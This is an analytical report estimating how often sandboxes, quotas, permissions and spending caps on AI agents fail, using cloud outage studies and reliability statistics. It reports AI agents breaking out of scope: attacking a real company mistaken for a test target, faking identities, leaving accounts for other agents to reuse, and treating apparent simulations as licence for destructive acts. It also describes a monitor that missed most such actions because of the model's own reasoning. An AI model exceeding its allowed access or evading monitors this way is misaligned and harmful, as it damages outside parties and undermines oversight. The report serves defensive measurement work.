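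Instructions influence agents, but not reliably. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23 per cent, and a firm prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task became less effective as Mythos 5 kept working. It stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of the model's own work followed it. A run of many hours has hundreds of turns, so a single sentence at the beginning may have little influence by the end. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary from which the agent resumed its work,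 the agent still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. They point out that operators would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might have more influence.

None of these experiments directly compares the claim with the instruction, or either with silence. Agents went out of scope far more often in AISI's test, where the prompt made no false claim about access, than in Irregular's exercises, where it did. These counts can't isolate the effect of the false claim, because every agent in AISI's test had the internet openly available, while most of those in Irregular's exercises probably never discovered that they could reach it. The argument that a false claim is worse than none therefore rests on how an agent should reason from the claim, and on the replays, in which some agents took a prohibition more seriously than evidence that their target was real.

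Anthropic also recommends that partners have a model try to escape the sandbox before the real tests begin, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. An instruction to report would be useful in ordinary prompts too. If the planner's agent is told not to use the internet and to report any connection that works, it may reveal an open path that nobody knew about. An agent told only that it has no access will see nothing to report, because it has reason to think that anything it reaches is part of the exercise.

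## What share of cloud incidents comes from configuration errors?

Configuration accounts for between about a sixth and a third of cloud incidents in published counts, depending on what is measured. None of the counts has a separate category for failures of resource limits. They include all causes of cloud outages, from cut cables to mistyped addresses, and wrong quotas or permissions are only a small part of the total.

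### The main counts

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* has the largest sample, thousands of the company's internal post-mortems from 2010 to 2017. These follow a standard template that records both an outage's trigger and its root cause. New program versions triggered 37 per cent of the outages, and configuration pushes, in which engineers send new settings to running systems, triggered 31 per cent. Changes in user behaviour came next at 9 per cent, and hardware triggered only 2 per cent.

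For *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) collected status reports and user complaints about cloud services, websites and online games. To study causes, they read the cloud companies' published reports from 2020 and sorted them by hand into seven classes. Configuration errors were the most common cause at Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, ahead of overload and network problems. The researchers left out Amazon because only 2.1 per cent of its events had a stated cause. At Azure and Google Cloud, 122 events, or 46 per cent, had no stated cause, so the ranking rests on about 136 reports. Talluri and colleagues write that configuration caused the majority of outages, but they also describe several leading causes for outages in a single region, so "majority" may just mean the largest group.

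*Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (Bunschoten, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, gives a lower figure. Bunschoten downloaded 979 incident reports from Google's public status pages in May 2025 and kept the 258 that contained the term "root cause". Of these, 44 (17 per cent) described a configuration error. Overload (57) and faults in the code (53) were more common. Another 56 were too vague to classify, and excluding them raises the configuration share to 22 per cent.

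The newest figures come from a survey of data-centre operators in February and March 2026, reported in *Annual outage analysis 2026* by the Uptime Institute, a research and consulting firm (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026). Among 122 respondents who had suffered a major network outage in the past three years, 41 per cent named configuration or change management failures as one of the most common causes, a higher share than for any other cause. Among 74 respondents with major outages of IT systems or software, 51 per cent named these failures, slightly fewer than the 53 per cent who named software or firmware faults.

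Each respondent could name up to three causes, so these percentages are not shares of outages. The answers about network outages add up to 199 per cent. Configuration makes up about 21 per cent of all answers for networks and 27 per cent for IT systems. These shares are much closer to the other counts.

Older studies ranked configuration lower. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used news and public post-mortems to study 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. According to *Paper Review* (2016), a blog post on the study, 355 of the outages had no known cause. Among the rest, upgrades, network problems and bugs were all more common than configuration. A frequently quoted figure of 27 per cent, which appears in *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016), refers to technical support cases at a large US storage company, which customers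 can open even when no service has stopped.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Internal post-mortems, by trigger | 2010–2017 | 31% |
| Talluri and colleagues | Azure and Google Cloud reports, by stated cause | 2020 | Largest group |
| Bunschoten | Public Google reports that mention a root cause | Up to May 2025 | 17% |
| Donnellan and colleagues | Operators naming it for network outages | Past three years, asked in 2026 | 41% |
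| Donnellan and colleagues | Operators naming it for IT-system outages | Past three years, asked in 2026 | 51% |
| *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* | Support cases at one storage company | Published 2016 | 27% |

### Trigger and root cause

A trigger is the event that starts an outage. A root cause is the underlying weakness without which that event would have done little harm. Google publishes a second table for root causes, and configuration is not among its top five categories. Software leads with 41 per cent, followed by failures in the development process with 20 and complex system behaviour with 17. The fifth category is network failure, with 2.75 per cent. Configuration triggers 31 per cent of Google's outages, but as a separate root-cause category it could account for no more than 2.75 per cent.

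The figures differ this much because a configuration push can trigger a fault that was already in the program, even when the new settings are correct. In Google's outage of June 2025, the blank fields in the quota policy were the trigger, and the missing error handling was the root cause. An old configuration error can also cause an outage without a recent push, as happened at Google in December 2020, when the error was two months old. The 31 per cent could therefore be higher or lower than the share of incidents caused by configuration errors.

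Some outages fit several categories. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (Cetin, 2023) summarises Amazon's explanation of an outage in November 2020. Amazon had added capacity to Kinesis, a service that processes streams of data. This pushed all of its servers past the maximum number of threads (strands of work that a program runs in parallel) that the operating system's configuration allowed. Different researchers might classify this as a capacity, load or configuration problem. It is relevant to the study of limits because a compute limit blocked legitimate work when nobody had adjusted it to the new size of the system.

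### Who classifies, and which incidents they see

Outsiders know less about an outage than the company's engineers and often have only one paragraph to work from. Bunschoten labelled 50 reports alone and used a language model to label the other 208. The model's labels matched the manual ones about 88 per cent of the time. Misclassifying five reports would change the configuration share by two percentage points, which is tolerable here.

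Differences in definition matter more. Parametrix's *"Critical" cloud service outages up by nearly one fifth in 2024* attributes 68 per cent of that year's events to human error. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and uses its own monitoring data. The Uptime Institute generally treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause. Of the 220 operators who answered its question about human error, 92 per cent said it had contributed to their outages. An outage caused by a mistyped quota could therefore count as human error in Parametrix's figures and as a configuration problem in the Uptime Institute's. Parametrix's 68 per cent also includes many mistakes other than configuration errors, so it shouldn't appear in a list of configuration shares.

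The share also depends on the size of the outages sampled. Talluri and colleagues found that configuration was by far the most common cause of outages that affected several regions, while overload and failing machines were also leading causes of outages within single regions. This makes sense because a new setting can reach every region within seconds, whereas a broken machine is in one place. Collections of famous outages will therefore contain a higher share of configuration errors than a complete log would. Donnellan and colleagues list ten major outages of 2025 in their highest severity category, and four of them, including Cloudflare's in November, have "configuration error" in the cause column.

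That makes the gap between Google's internal 31 per cent and Bunschoten's 17 per cent more surprising. Google presumably publishes reports mainly on its larger outages, which should raise Bunschoten's figure, since it comes from public reports. The figures probably differ because Google's counts triggers while Bunschoten's counts root causes, though they also cover different periods.

Companies don't publish every failure. Cetin identified 808 failures at Amazon, Microsoft and Google from user complaints between 2018 and 2020. Complaints about Amazon in October 2019 were the second highest of any month, but Cetin found no outage reported on Amazon's status page. Other sources described an attack on Amazon's infrastructure. Even when a report exists, it may not give a cause. *The Cloud's Cloudy Moment*, a 2013 survey, found a stated cause for only 78 of 112 outages.

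Leaving out the reports that give no cause will bias the share unless they resemble the others. Bunschoten suspects that Google may be less open about embarrassing causes, and a mistyped setting is arguably more embarrassing than a power cut. But a configuration error is often easy to identify, because the service recovers when engineers restore the old setting. The bias could therefore go in either direction, and it could be large. Across Bunschoten's full set of 979 reports, the share would be about 4 per cent if none of the unclassified reports involved a configuration error, and 84 per cent if all of them did.

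### Studies of configuration errors alone

Two studies covered only configuration errors, so they cannot show what share of incidents those errors cause, but they describe the errors in more detail. In *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011) examined 546 cases, 309 from a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source programs. They divided the errors into wrong parameters, incompatible versions and problems with components.

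Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*, argue that this scheme overlooks errors in which the value is legal but wrong. Their example is a memory limit set so low that the program ran out of memory when it loaded a large dataset. Quotas can be wrong in the same way. If an operator types a maximum of 64,000 processors instead of 64, a program that checks only the format will accept it, because both values are legal.

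Liu and colleagues started from 168,054 questions that users had posted about databases, web servers and similar software. They kept 772 in which a change of settings had solved the problem. In 272 cases the software could not get a resource it needed, in 259 the user had misunderstood what a setting did, in 171 the settings broke a rule of the software, and in 100 the components did not fit together. (These add up to 802, presumably because some cases belong to more than one group.)

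In 70 cases, a security policy such as a firewall rule or a file permission blocked access that the user wanted. The study has no matching category for policies that allowed too much access, but one of its cases illustrates this error. A user of the database program MySQL tried to stop it from accepting network connections by disabling the lines that set its address and port. MySQL used its default network settings instead and kept accepting connections, because a different setting turns networking off.

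Liu and colleagues call 112 of their cases silent because the software deviated from what the user expected without an obvious symptom such as a crash. But the users had noticed something was wrong and asked about it on a forum, so these cases don't include limits that failed without anyone noticing.

### Sorting CloudIR-Bench by type of limit

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is the best public source for counting failures of limits. The researchers built it to test how well language models can work out the cause of an incident from its symptoms. It contains 950 incident reports from five systems: 429 from the software company Atlassian, 176 from Google Cloud, 144 from GitHub, 120 from Azure and 81 from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Engineers describe the root cause in their own words in 911 of them. The researchers left out Amazon's reports, which are thorough,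 because they found only 17.

Tran and colleagues mention configuration errors and resource exhaustion among the types of failure in the collection, but they don't say how many failures were of each type. Nobody seems to have published a count of the collection's failures of quotas, permissions or spending controls either.

Such a count could begin by searching the 911 causes for words like "quota", "limit", "throttle", "permission", "credential" and "budget". The search should be broad, because readers can discard false hits but won't see the reports it misses. Reading a random sample of the remaining reports would give an estimate of how many it missed.

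Two people would then read each hit independently and record which resource the limit applied to, whether it blocked too much or let too much through, and whether the fault was in the stored policy, the meter or the enforcement point. They would also have to decide whether the limit failed at all, because a limit that rejects excess traffic during a surge has worked as intended, even if it appears in the report as part of the outage.

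The raw percentage on which the two readers agree would be misleading, because failures of limits are probably rare in the collection. Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two readers each find a quota failure in 5 per cent of the reports, they would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance alone, mostly by both answering no. If they actually agree on 95 per cent, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.47. Tran and colleagues reached a kappa of about 0.9 when they marked the summaries, causes and repairs in the Azure and Google reports, but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian, which supply 60 per cent of the collection. Readers trying to identify what kind of limit failed would probably disagree at least as often.

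For example, one of the reports covers an incident in April 2022, when Gmail delayed or rejected some incoming messages for about an hour. According to Google, a configuration change had "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic", and Gmail asked the senders of the rejected messages to try again later. That sounds like a rate limit set too low, but Google doesn't name the setting, so a careful reader would have to mark the type of limit as unclear.

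A language model could do the first reading, but rare categories are difficult for it too. Suppose 30 of the 911 reports describe a quota failure, and the model flags all 30 but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 44 reports by mistake, more than the 30 it flagged correctly, so a person would still have to check every flagged report.

### What outage reports leave out

Even a perfect count of these reports would provide little evidence about limits that let too much through. Talluri and colleagues define a failure as a cloud service being unable to provide some or all of its functions to some or all of its users. A quota that allows an agent 500 machines instead of two does not meet that definition, because all of the agent's requests succeed. Amazon's machines were working properly when the DN42 agent ran up its bill, so Amazon's status page would have shown no incident.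 The internet path in Irregular's exercises stayed open for months without stopping any service.

The survey has the same gap. The Uptime Institute's database of public outages includes only those with a noticeable effect on users. Donnellan and colleagues explain that it generally leaves out security breaches unless they interrupt a service completely. If someone copies a company's data through an overly broad permission, the breach doesn't count because the service keeps running.

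Permission failures appear in outage records when the excess access breaks something. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, stopped a service that car-rental firms relied on. But an outage log could easily list such a case under data loss or human error, so a search for permission failures might miss it. Failures of spending controls are probably the rarest in these records, because an overspend doesn't interrupt anything and a cap that wrongly blocks one customer affects too few people to appear on a status page.

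A short calculation shows how strong the bias could be. Suppose limits wrongly let requests through *k* times as often as they wrongly block them, and operators publish a report on a fraction *b* of the wrongful blocks and a fraction *p* of the wrongful passes. The share of reports that describe wrongful blocks is then

*b* / (*b* + *k* × *p*).

If *b* were 50 per cent and *p* were 1 per cent (both invented values), and wrongful passes were ten times as common as wrongful blocks, 83 per cent of the reports would still describe blocks. Wrongful passes would have to be 50 times as common as wrongful blocks to make up half of the reports.

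Evidence of limits that let too much through has to come from other records, such as invoices, access logs and transcripts of agents' work, which providers rarely publish. Anthropic, for example, searched its own transcripts and found break-ins that no outage report would have recorded.

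## How often does a limit fail, and how sure can one be?

A limit's failure rate is the number of times it failed divided by the number of times it could have failed. Outage reports, invoices and transcripts can provide the first number but usually not the second, so the public record supports a numerical estimate for only a few limits on AI agents. The best figures come from the network incidents of 2026, and they are more useful for understanding what agents do after a limit fails than for estimating how often limits fail.

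### What to divide by

Configuration pushes triggered 31 per cent of the outages in Google's post-mortems. This figure is a share of outages, so it depends on how often other things fail. If Google halved the outages from all other causes and left its configuration work unchanged, the share would rise to 47 per cent. To calculate the chance that a push causes an outage, one would also need the total number of pushes, most of which presumably did no harm.

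The 950 cloud incidents collected by Tran and colleagues have the same drawback, since a collection of incidents has no record of the quotas that worked. Counting the quota failures among the incidents could still show how quotas fail.

There are several sensible ways to calculate a limit's failure rate. Dividing the number of broken limits by the number in use gives the chance that a randomly chosen limit is broken. Dividing the number of failures by the number of years over which they occurred gives failures per year. Engineers who design safety equipment often use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a limit does not act when it should. To calculate this, they need to know the number of demands, which are the times when the limit should have acted.

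These rates can differ widely for the same set of limits. Suppose the transport planner's employer has set 1,000 quotas and mistyped 10 of them, so 1 per cent are broken. During the year, agents make 20 requests that exceed what the employer meant to allow. If all 20 fall under correct quotas, the employer records no failures. If one agent with a mistyped quota makes 15 of the 20, the limits fail on 75 per cent of demands.

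Demands are also hard to count, because a log of refusals leaves out every request that a broken limit let through. An operator who counts demands from that log will conclude that the limit worked every time, even if it sometimes failed.

### How much a small count can prove

If failures are rare and independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *μ*, the probability of seeing exactly *k* failures is

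*e*^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* / *k*!

A 95 per cent interval gives the range of expected numbers of failures that are compatible with an observed count. If the expected number were at the lower end, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed, and if it were at the upper end, only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing that many or fewer. For three observed failures, the interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77, so the upper estimate is 14 times the lower one. For 100 failures, it runs from about 81 to 122.

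Even when no failures have been observed, the number of trials puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound after *n* trials with no failures is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". An operator whose agents have completed 500 tasks without a breach can say that the rate is probably below 0.6 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 tasks without a breach.

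The rule assumes that the operator would have noticed a failure. Operators usually don't notice silent failures, so 500 tasks without a *known* breach may prove very little.

### Anthropic's July count

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs. That is 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 6.2. The three incidents involved six runs, or 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval of 1.6 to 9.3.

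The interval for six runs is too narrow, because four of them were runs of the same exercise in which the model mistook the same real company for its target. Those four may even have influenced each other, since the model found user accounts in the company's database that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. The four runs are closer to one event than to four, so the interval based on three incidents is safer.

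The fourth incident came from runs that the July search missed, so it does not belong in this sample. Dividing four incidents by 141,006 runs would count the incident but not the runs it came from, and Anthropic has not said how many runs were missed. If the search missed 1,000 runs, the combined rate would be 2.8 incidents per 100,000 runs. If it missed as many runs as the July sample contained, the rate would be 1.4. Both rates are well within the interval for the first three incidents.

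The missed set still weakens the July estimate, because a Poisson interval accounts for chance but not for gaps in a search. Some affected runs are hard to recognise even from the transcript. Anthropic later tried one of its AI monitors on the run in which Mythos 5 published harmful software. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. The monitor flagged about half when it could not see that reasoning.

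Anthropic did not use that monitor to search for incidents, and its later, much wider search found nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, although that search also relied on an AI model. If the July search had caught only half of the affected runs, the true rate in the sample would be 8.5 per 100,000.

Four incidents in the 481 million transcripts of the wider search is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. This is far lower than 2.1 per 100,000 because Anthropic had added transcripts from training, from tests unrelated to cybersecurity and from sub-agents, not because any limit had become more reliable. In most of the added transcripts, the agent probably had no reason to attack anything. An organisation can make almost any failure rate look small by including enough runs in which a failure was unlikely.

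### Why this is not the limit's failure rate

For an incident to enter Anthropic's count, the network had to be open when it should have been closed, and the agent had to go through the opening and break into something. The chance of an incident in a run is therefore a product:

P(incident) = P(limit open) × P(agent uses the opening, if the limit is open).

Only P(limit open) measures the reliability of the limit. If the internet was open by mistake during a run and the agent never noticed, the limit still failed, but the six do not include that run.

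Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs as ones in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". If this means that Claude could get online in all of them, the limit failed every time, and 4.3 per 100,000 is the chance that an agent uses the access it has. More likely, it means that Anthropic couldn't rule out access before the review, since the review was meant to find out where a model had been able to get online. The number of runs in which the limit failed would then be unknown.

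The next table shows how many open runs it would take to produce six affected ones, depending on how often an agent uses an opening. The 8.2 per cent in the top row is the rate in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, and the bottom row is the case where every run was open.

| Chance that an agent uses the opening | Open runs needed | Share of the 141,006 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 73 | 0.05% |
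| 1% | 600 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 60,000 | 43% |
| 0.0043% | 141,006 | 100% |

The same six runs are compatible with a limit that failed in one run out of 2,000 and with a limit that never worked. The lower rows seem more plausible to me than the top one because, according to Irregular, agents seldom left the simulation.

The limit's reliability should also be measured per exercise rather than per run. All runs of an exercise normally start from the same configuration, so the network is open in all of them or in none. The number of independent chances for the limit to fail is therefore closer to the number of exercises, which must be far smaller than the 141,006 runs. Cybench, the first set of cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic used, had 40.

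Suppose the July sample covered 200 exercises (an invented number). Anthropic says the three incidents happened in different exercises, so at least 1.5 per cent of the exercises were open (interval 0.3 to 4.4 per cent). If Irregular is right that all the disclosures go back to one underlying issue, there was only one independent failure, and the estimate falls to 0.5 per cent (interval 0.01 to 2.8 per cent). Both estimates are hundreds of times higher than 2.1 per 100,000, and both are too low if some exercises were open but no agent took advantage.

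Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations is compatible with Anthropic's count but has the same problems. Even a low rate per run can add up to a substantial risk over many runs. Before a model's release, Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations within two or three days. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 independent simulations would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one incident.

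### How often agents use an opening

UK AISI deliberately left the internet open in its exercise, so every run had an opening. The share of runs in which an agent went out of scope therefore estimates the second part of the product directly. An agent did so in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. The Poisson formula is only rough for shares this large. Wilson's method, a standard alternative for proportions, gives an interval of 4.5 to 14.4 per cent.

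If each run has an 8.2 per cent chance of a crossing, ten runs have a 57 per cent chance of at least one, because 1 − (1 − 0.082)¹⁰ is about 0.57. The ends of the interval give a range of 37 to 79 per cent. An operator who leaves a network open under such conditions should therefore expect a crossing within a day's testing rather than once in several years.

The average hides large differences between the seven models in the exercise.

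| Model | Runs | Runs with a crossing | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% |

Mythos 5 alone has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one crossing in ten runs. For the other five models, the rule of three gives an upper bound high enough that they may have been no safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few runs for each model, the table can show that Mythos 5 was unusual but can't rank the rest.

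All of these intervals assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. According to UK AISI, one agent left public messages telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If five of the ten crossings happened only because of what earlier agents had left behind (the real number isn't known), the rate without such help would be 4.1 per cent. Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by 122 runs would also be a mistake because, according to UK AISI, the actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one sustained effort.

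The exercise also differed from ordinary use. The agents had orders to attack, the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off, and in some runs the faulty prompt made the task look impossible. UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The planner's agent has orders to analyse ticket data, so 8.2 per cent is probably far too high for it, though one can only guess by how much.

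### Why the conditions matter so much

In Anthropic's simulation of these incidents, a model could finish the task only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent, Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, and Sonnet 5, a smaller model, in 12 per cent.

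These percentages are not estimates for real systems, because another AI model ran the simulation and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, which Anthropic thinks raised the rates. The Claude models also took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. An agent that attacks a simulation it has recognised may behave better on the real internet, though Mythos 5 mistakenly reached the same conclusion there.

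At the other extreme, Anthropic searched the training of Mythos 5 for episodes in which the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. It found this in about 0.025 per cent of episodes, mostly in one group of tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of design flaws. The simulated exercise and the training search measured somewhat different behaviour, but the 82 per cent rate in the exercise is more than 3,000 times the rate in training for the same model. A "misuse rate" for a model would be meaningless without a description of the task.

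Impossible tasks seem to account for much of this variation. Some runs of UK AISI's exercise included them, Anthropic built its simulation around one, and they recur among the flawed training tasks. An operator who wants to estimate the chance that an agent will use an opening should therefore first estimate how often the agent's tasks are impossible, for example because a file is missing or a server is down. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions needed to provoke the harmful actions arise in deployment.

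The length of a run also affects the measured failure rate. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. A test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have recorded no failure. Short tests therefore can't establish the failure rate of agents that work for a day or more, and two organisations' rates per run may not be comparable if their runs differ in length.

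The chance that an agent uses an opening also changes with every new model, whereas a misconfigured firewall stays open whichever model runs behind it. Operators can therefore expect estimates of agent behaviour to go out of date faster than estimates of how often people misconfigure networks. In Anthropic's simulation, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was about two-fifths of that for Mythos 5. If the same ratio had held in UK AISI's exercise, Mythos 5.1 would have gone out of scope in about 8 per cent of its runs, but the tests differ in so many ways that this is little more than speculation.

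### Many small risks or one large one

If each sandbox has a 1 per cent chance of being open by mistake, and an agent uses an opening in 8.2 per cent of runs, the chance of an incident in a given run is 0.082 per cent, or about 1 in 1,200. Multiplying the two chances in this way gives the average number of incidents, but not how they will be distributed.

Now suppose the planner's employer makes 1,000 runs. If somebody configures each sandbox separately, the mistakes are independent, and the chance of at least one incident is about 56 per cent. If all the runs use copies of one sandbox, there is a 99 per cent chance that it is closed and nothing happens, and a 1 per cent chance that it is open and about 82 runs end in an incident. The expected number of incidents is 0.82 in both cases.

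Agents' sandboxes are usually copies of a template, so the shared case is more realistic. An employer with a shared sandbox will most likely see no incidents. A record of 1,000 clean runs is evidence that this sandbox is not open, since an open one would almost certainly have led to an incident by then if the agents behave as assumed. It is almost no evidence about the next template, because the employer has tested only one. The employer may nevertheless conclude that the limit is excellent, since the rule of three seems to put the incident rate below 0.3 per cent.

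The Irregular incidents look much like this from outside, with none known for months and then reports from several AI companies within weeks.

### Defects in more than a tenth of training environments

One figure from Anthropic is a share of set-ups instead of runs. AI companies train models through thousands of trials on automated tasks. Each task has its own tools, files and scoring program, which together form a training environment. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and reviewed the existing ones. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs.

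The problems included tasks that a model could cheat on, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and Anthropic doesn't say how many environments had each. A misconfiguration also doesn't always involve a limit. In the same period, several wrong settings caused Anthropic to accidentally train on models' private reasoning, but those settings didn't give any agent more access than intended. So the share of environments with a broken limit could be close to zero or a large part of the 10 per cent.

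The figure may also undercount defects. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms, and it acknowledges that some flawed environments go undetected.

Anthropic had automated reviews and a team responsible for the quality of its environments, and at least one environment in ten still needed repair. A company that sets up a few agents in an afternoon is unlikely to do much better. I would not use 10 per cent as an estimate for any limit, but it makes the 1 per cent assumed in the sandbox example seem less extreme.

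### What is defensible for each kind of limit

For network limits, the evidence supports a range for how often harm occurs, but not for how often the limits fail. Cybersecurity tests like Anthropic's had about 0.4 to 9 incidents or affected runs per 100,000. Once the network is open, the chance that an agent goes out of scope during such a test ranges from below 1 per cent to about a third, depending mainly on the model. The evidence gives only a lower bound for the chance that the network is open. At least four exercises from one supplier had an open network, including the one from January, but the total number of exercises is not public. None of these numbers applies to office work or ordinary programming.

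Tenable reports that 52 per cent of non-human identities have overly broad permissions. Even allowing for a vendor's interest in large numbers, it is fairly safe to say that a substantial share of program accounts, probably tens of per cent, have excess access. That share corresponds to P(limit open). Nobody can multiply it by the chance that an agent uses the excess access, because that chance can't be estimated from lists of incidents.

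Scans like Tenable's can also mislead, because an automated finding is not always a real vulnerability. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a test copy of the institute's own research platform on Amazon's cloud. AI models that only read the source code produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" problems. An experienced engineer found that many were less serious than reported, impossible to exploit, or deliberate choices.

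The institute also gave an AI agent an ordinary researcher's access and let it try to reach data that a researcher should not see. The agent succeeded through a previously unknown misconfiguration that would have let one user reach other users' work. The live platform had the same fault. Before the exercise, an estimate based on known incidents would have put the number of such failures at zero. The exercise revealed at least one, but a failure rate can't be calculated because AISI doesn't report how many separate permission boundaries the agents tried to cross.

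How often a spending cap fails depends on what counts as a failure. If any spending above the set amount counts, caps that rely on delayed billing data fail almost every time an agent is still spending when it reaches them. This can be inferred from the metering lag without statistics. If a cap fails only when the overshoot exceeds what the documented delay would allow, failures are presumably much rarer, but the forum complaints about Gemini can't establish a rate because they don't show how many customers had caps or reached them. Google's billing fault of April 2026 affected an unknown number of customers at the same time, so a calculation that requires independent failures would count it as one.

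The number of customers who reach a cap is especially important because most caps probably never come into play in a given month. If a million customers have caps, 1,000 reach them and 50 report a large overrun (all invented figures), the failure rate is 0.005 per cent of all caps but 5 per cent of the caps that were reached. A provider could truthfully publish the lower figure, but an operator with a runaway agent needs the higher one.

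The evidence is weakest for quotas. Quota faults caused at least two major Google outages in the six years from 2020 to 2025, or about one every three years, with a Poisson interval from one in 25 years to slightly more than one a year. This estimate is probably biased upwards because it starts from outages that had already attracted attention. It also concerns quotas that blocked legitimate work. The outage record has no count of failures that let an agent take too much, and no count of quotas, so any rate for such failures based on it would be invented.

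### Which data would give a true rate

To estimate how often its limits fail, an organisation could list all of them, including any it believes it has but never configured, and test a random sample. It would send each sampled limit a harmless request that the limit should refuse. For a network limit, the request could be an attempt to contact an outside address that the organisation owns; for a permission, an attempt to read a dummy file; and for a quota, a request for slightly more than the intended maximum. The share of requests that get through estimates the probability of failure on demand.

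A test has to compare the limit with what the organisation meant to allow. If a tester takes the maximum from the stored policy, where a typo has set it to 64,000 processors, the system will refuse a request for 64,001 and the mistyped quota will pass the test. Somebody therefore has to write down the intended value separately before the test, preferably someone who hasn't seen the setting.

Spending caps are harder to test because the tester has to spend money. The tester could set a small cap on a separate project and run a program that keeps buying something cheap until the provider blocks it. Recording the overshoot in money and minutes is more useful than recording a pass or fail, which would hide the metering lag. The tester would need to repeat the test at different times of day and rates of spending.

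By the rule of three, if 300 limits all refuse the request, the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 limits with no failures. A single failure raises the required sample by more than half, to about 470 limits for the 1 per cent bound. The sample must consist of limits that people configured separately, because testing one template 3,000 times shows only that the template works.

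Few organisations have 3,000 separately configured sandboxes, so most probably could not demonstrate a low failure rate alone. Several companies could combine their results if they used the same definition of failure and disclosed which of them shared a supplier or a template.

Some of the necessary tests already take place for other reasons. Since August, Anthropic has asked its outside partners to check before every cybersecurity evaluation that the sandbox is closed. If the partners recorded the date, result and set-up of each check, they would have both numbers that the July count lacked. The dates matter because a limit that fails for a day is much less dangerous than one that fails for months, although each counts as one failure.

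A company could estimate the chance that agents use an opening by going back to every limit it found open and counting the runs that took place while it was open, those in which an agent connected to something outside, and those in which the agent then did something unauthorised. Anthropic could probably do much of this already for Irregular's exercises, since it has the transcripts. METR, the outside investigator, would be well placed to check the count, because its agreement with Anthropic also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

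## How much do extra layers and regular tests help?

Regular tests can measure how often limits fail, and they shorten the time a broken limit stays in use. Engineers who design safety equipment for chemical plants and oil platforms have worked out how much a test schedule or a second safeguard improves reliability. Their main standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical and electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when a tank is about to overflow. Such a system may go unneeded for years, and it can break during that time without anyone noticing.

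Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, divide a safety system into sensors, a logic solver that decides when to act, and a final element, such as a valve. A quota's meter, stored policy and enforcement point do roughly the same jobs. The system fails if any part fails, so when the parts' failure probabilities are small, the system's failure probability is roughly their sum. If each part of a quota breaks once every six years, the quota breaks about once every two years.

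### Half the test interval

Suppose a limit on the transport planner's agent breaks silently once every two years on average. A break can happen at any point between two tests, on average about halfway, and the limit then stays broken until the next test. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore about

PFD = *λ* × *τ* / 2,

where *λ* is the rate of silent breaks and *τ* is the time between tests. It is also the share of time during which the limit is broken.

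| Time between tests | Average PFD | Time broken per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.25 | 91 days |
| One month | 0.02 | 8 days |
| One day | 0.0007 | 6 hours |

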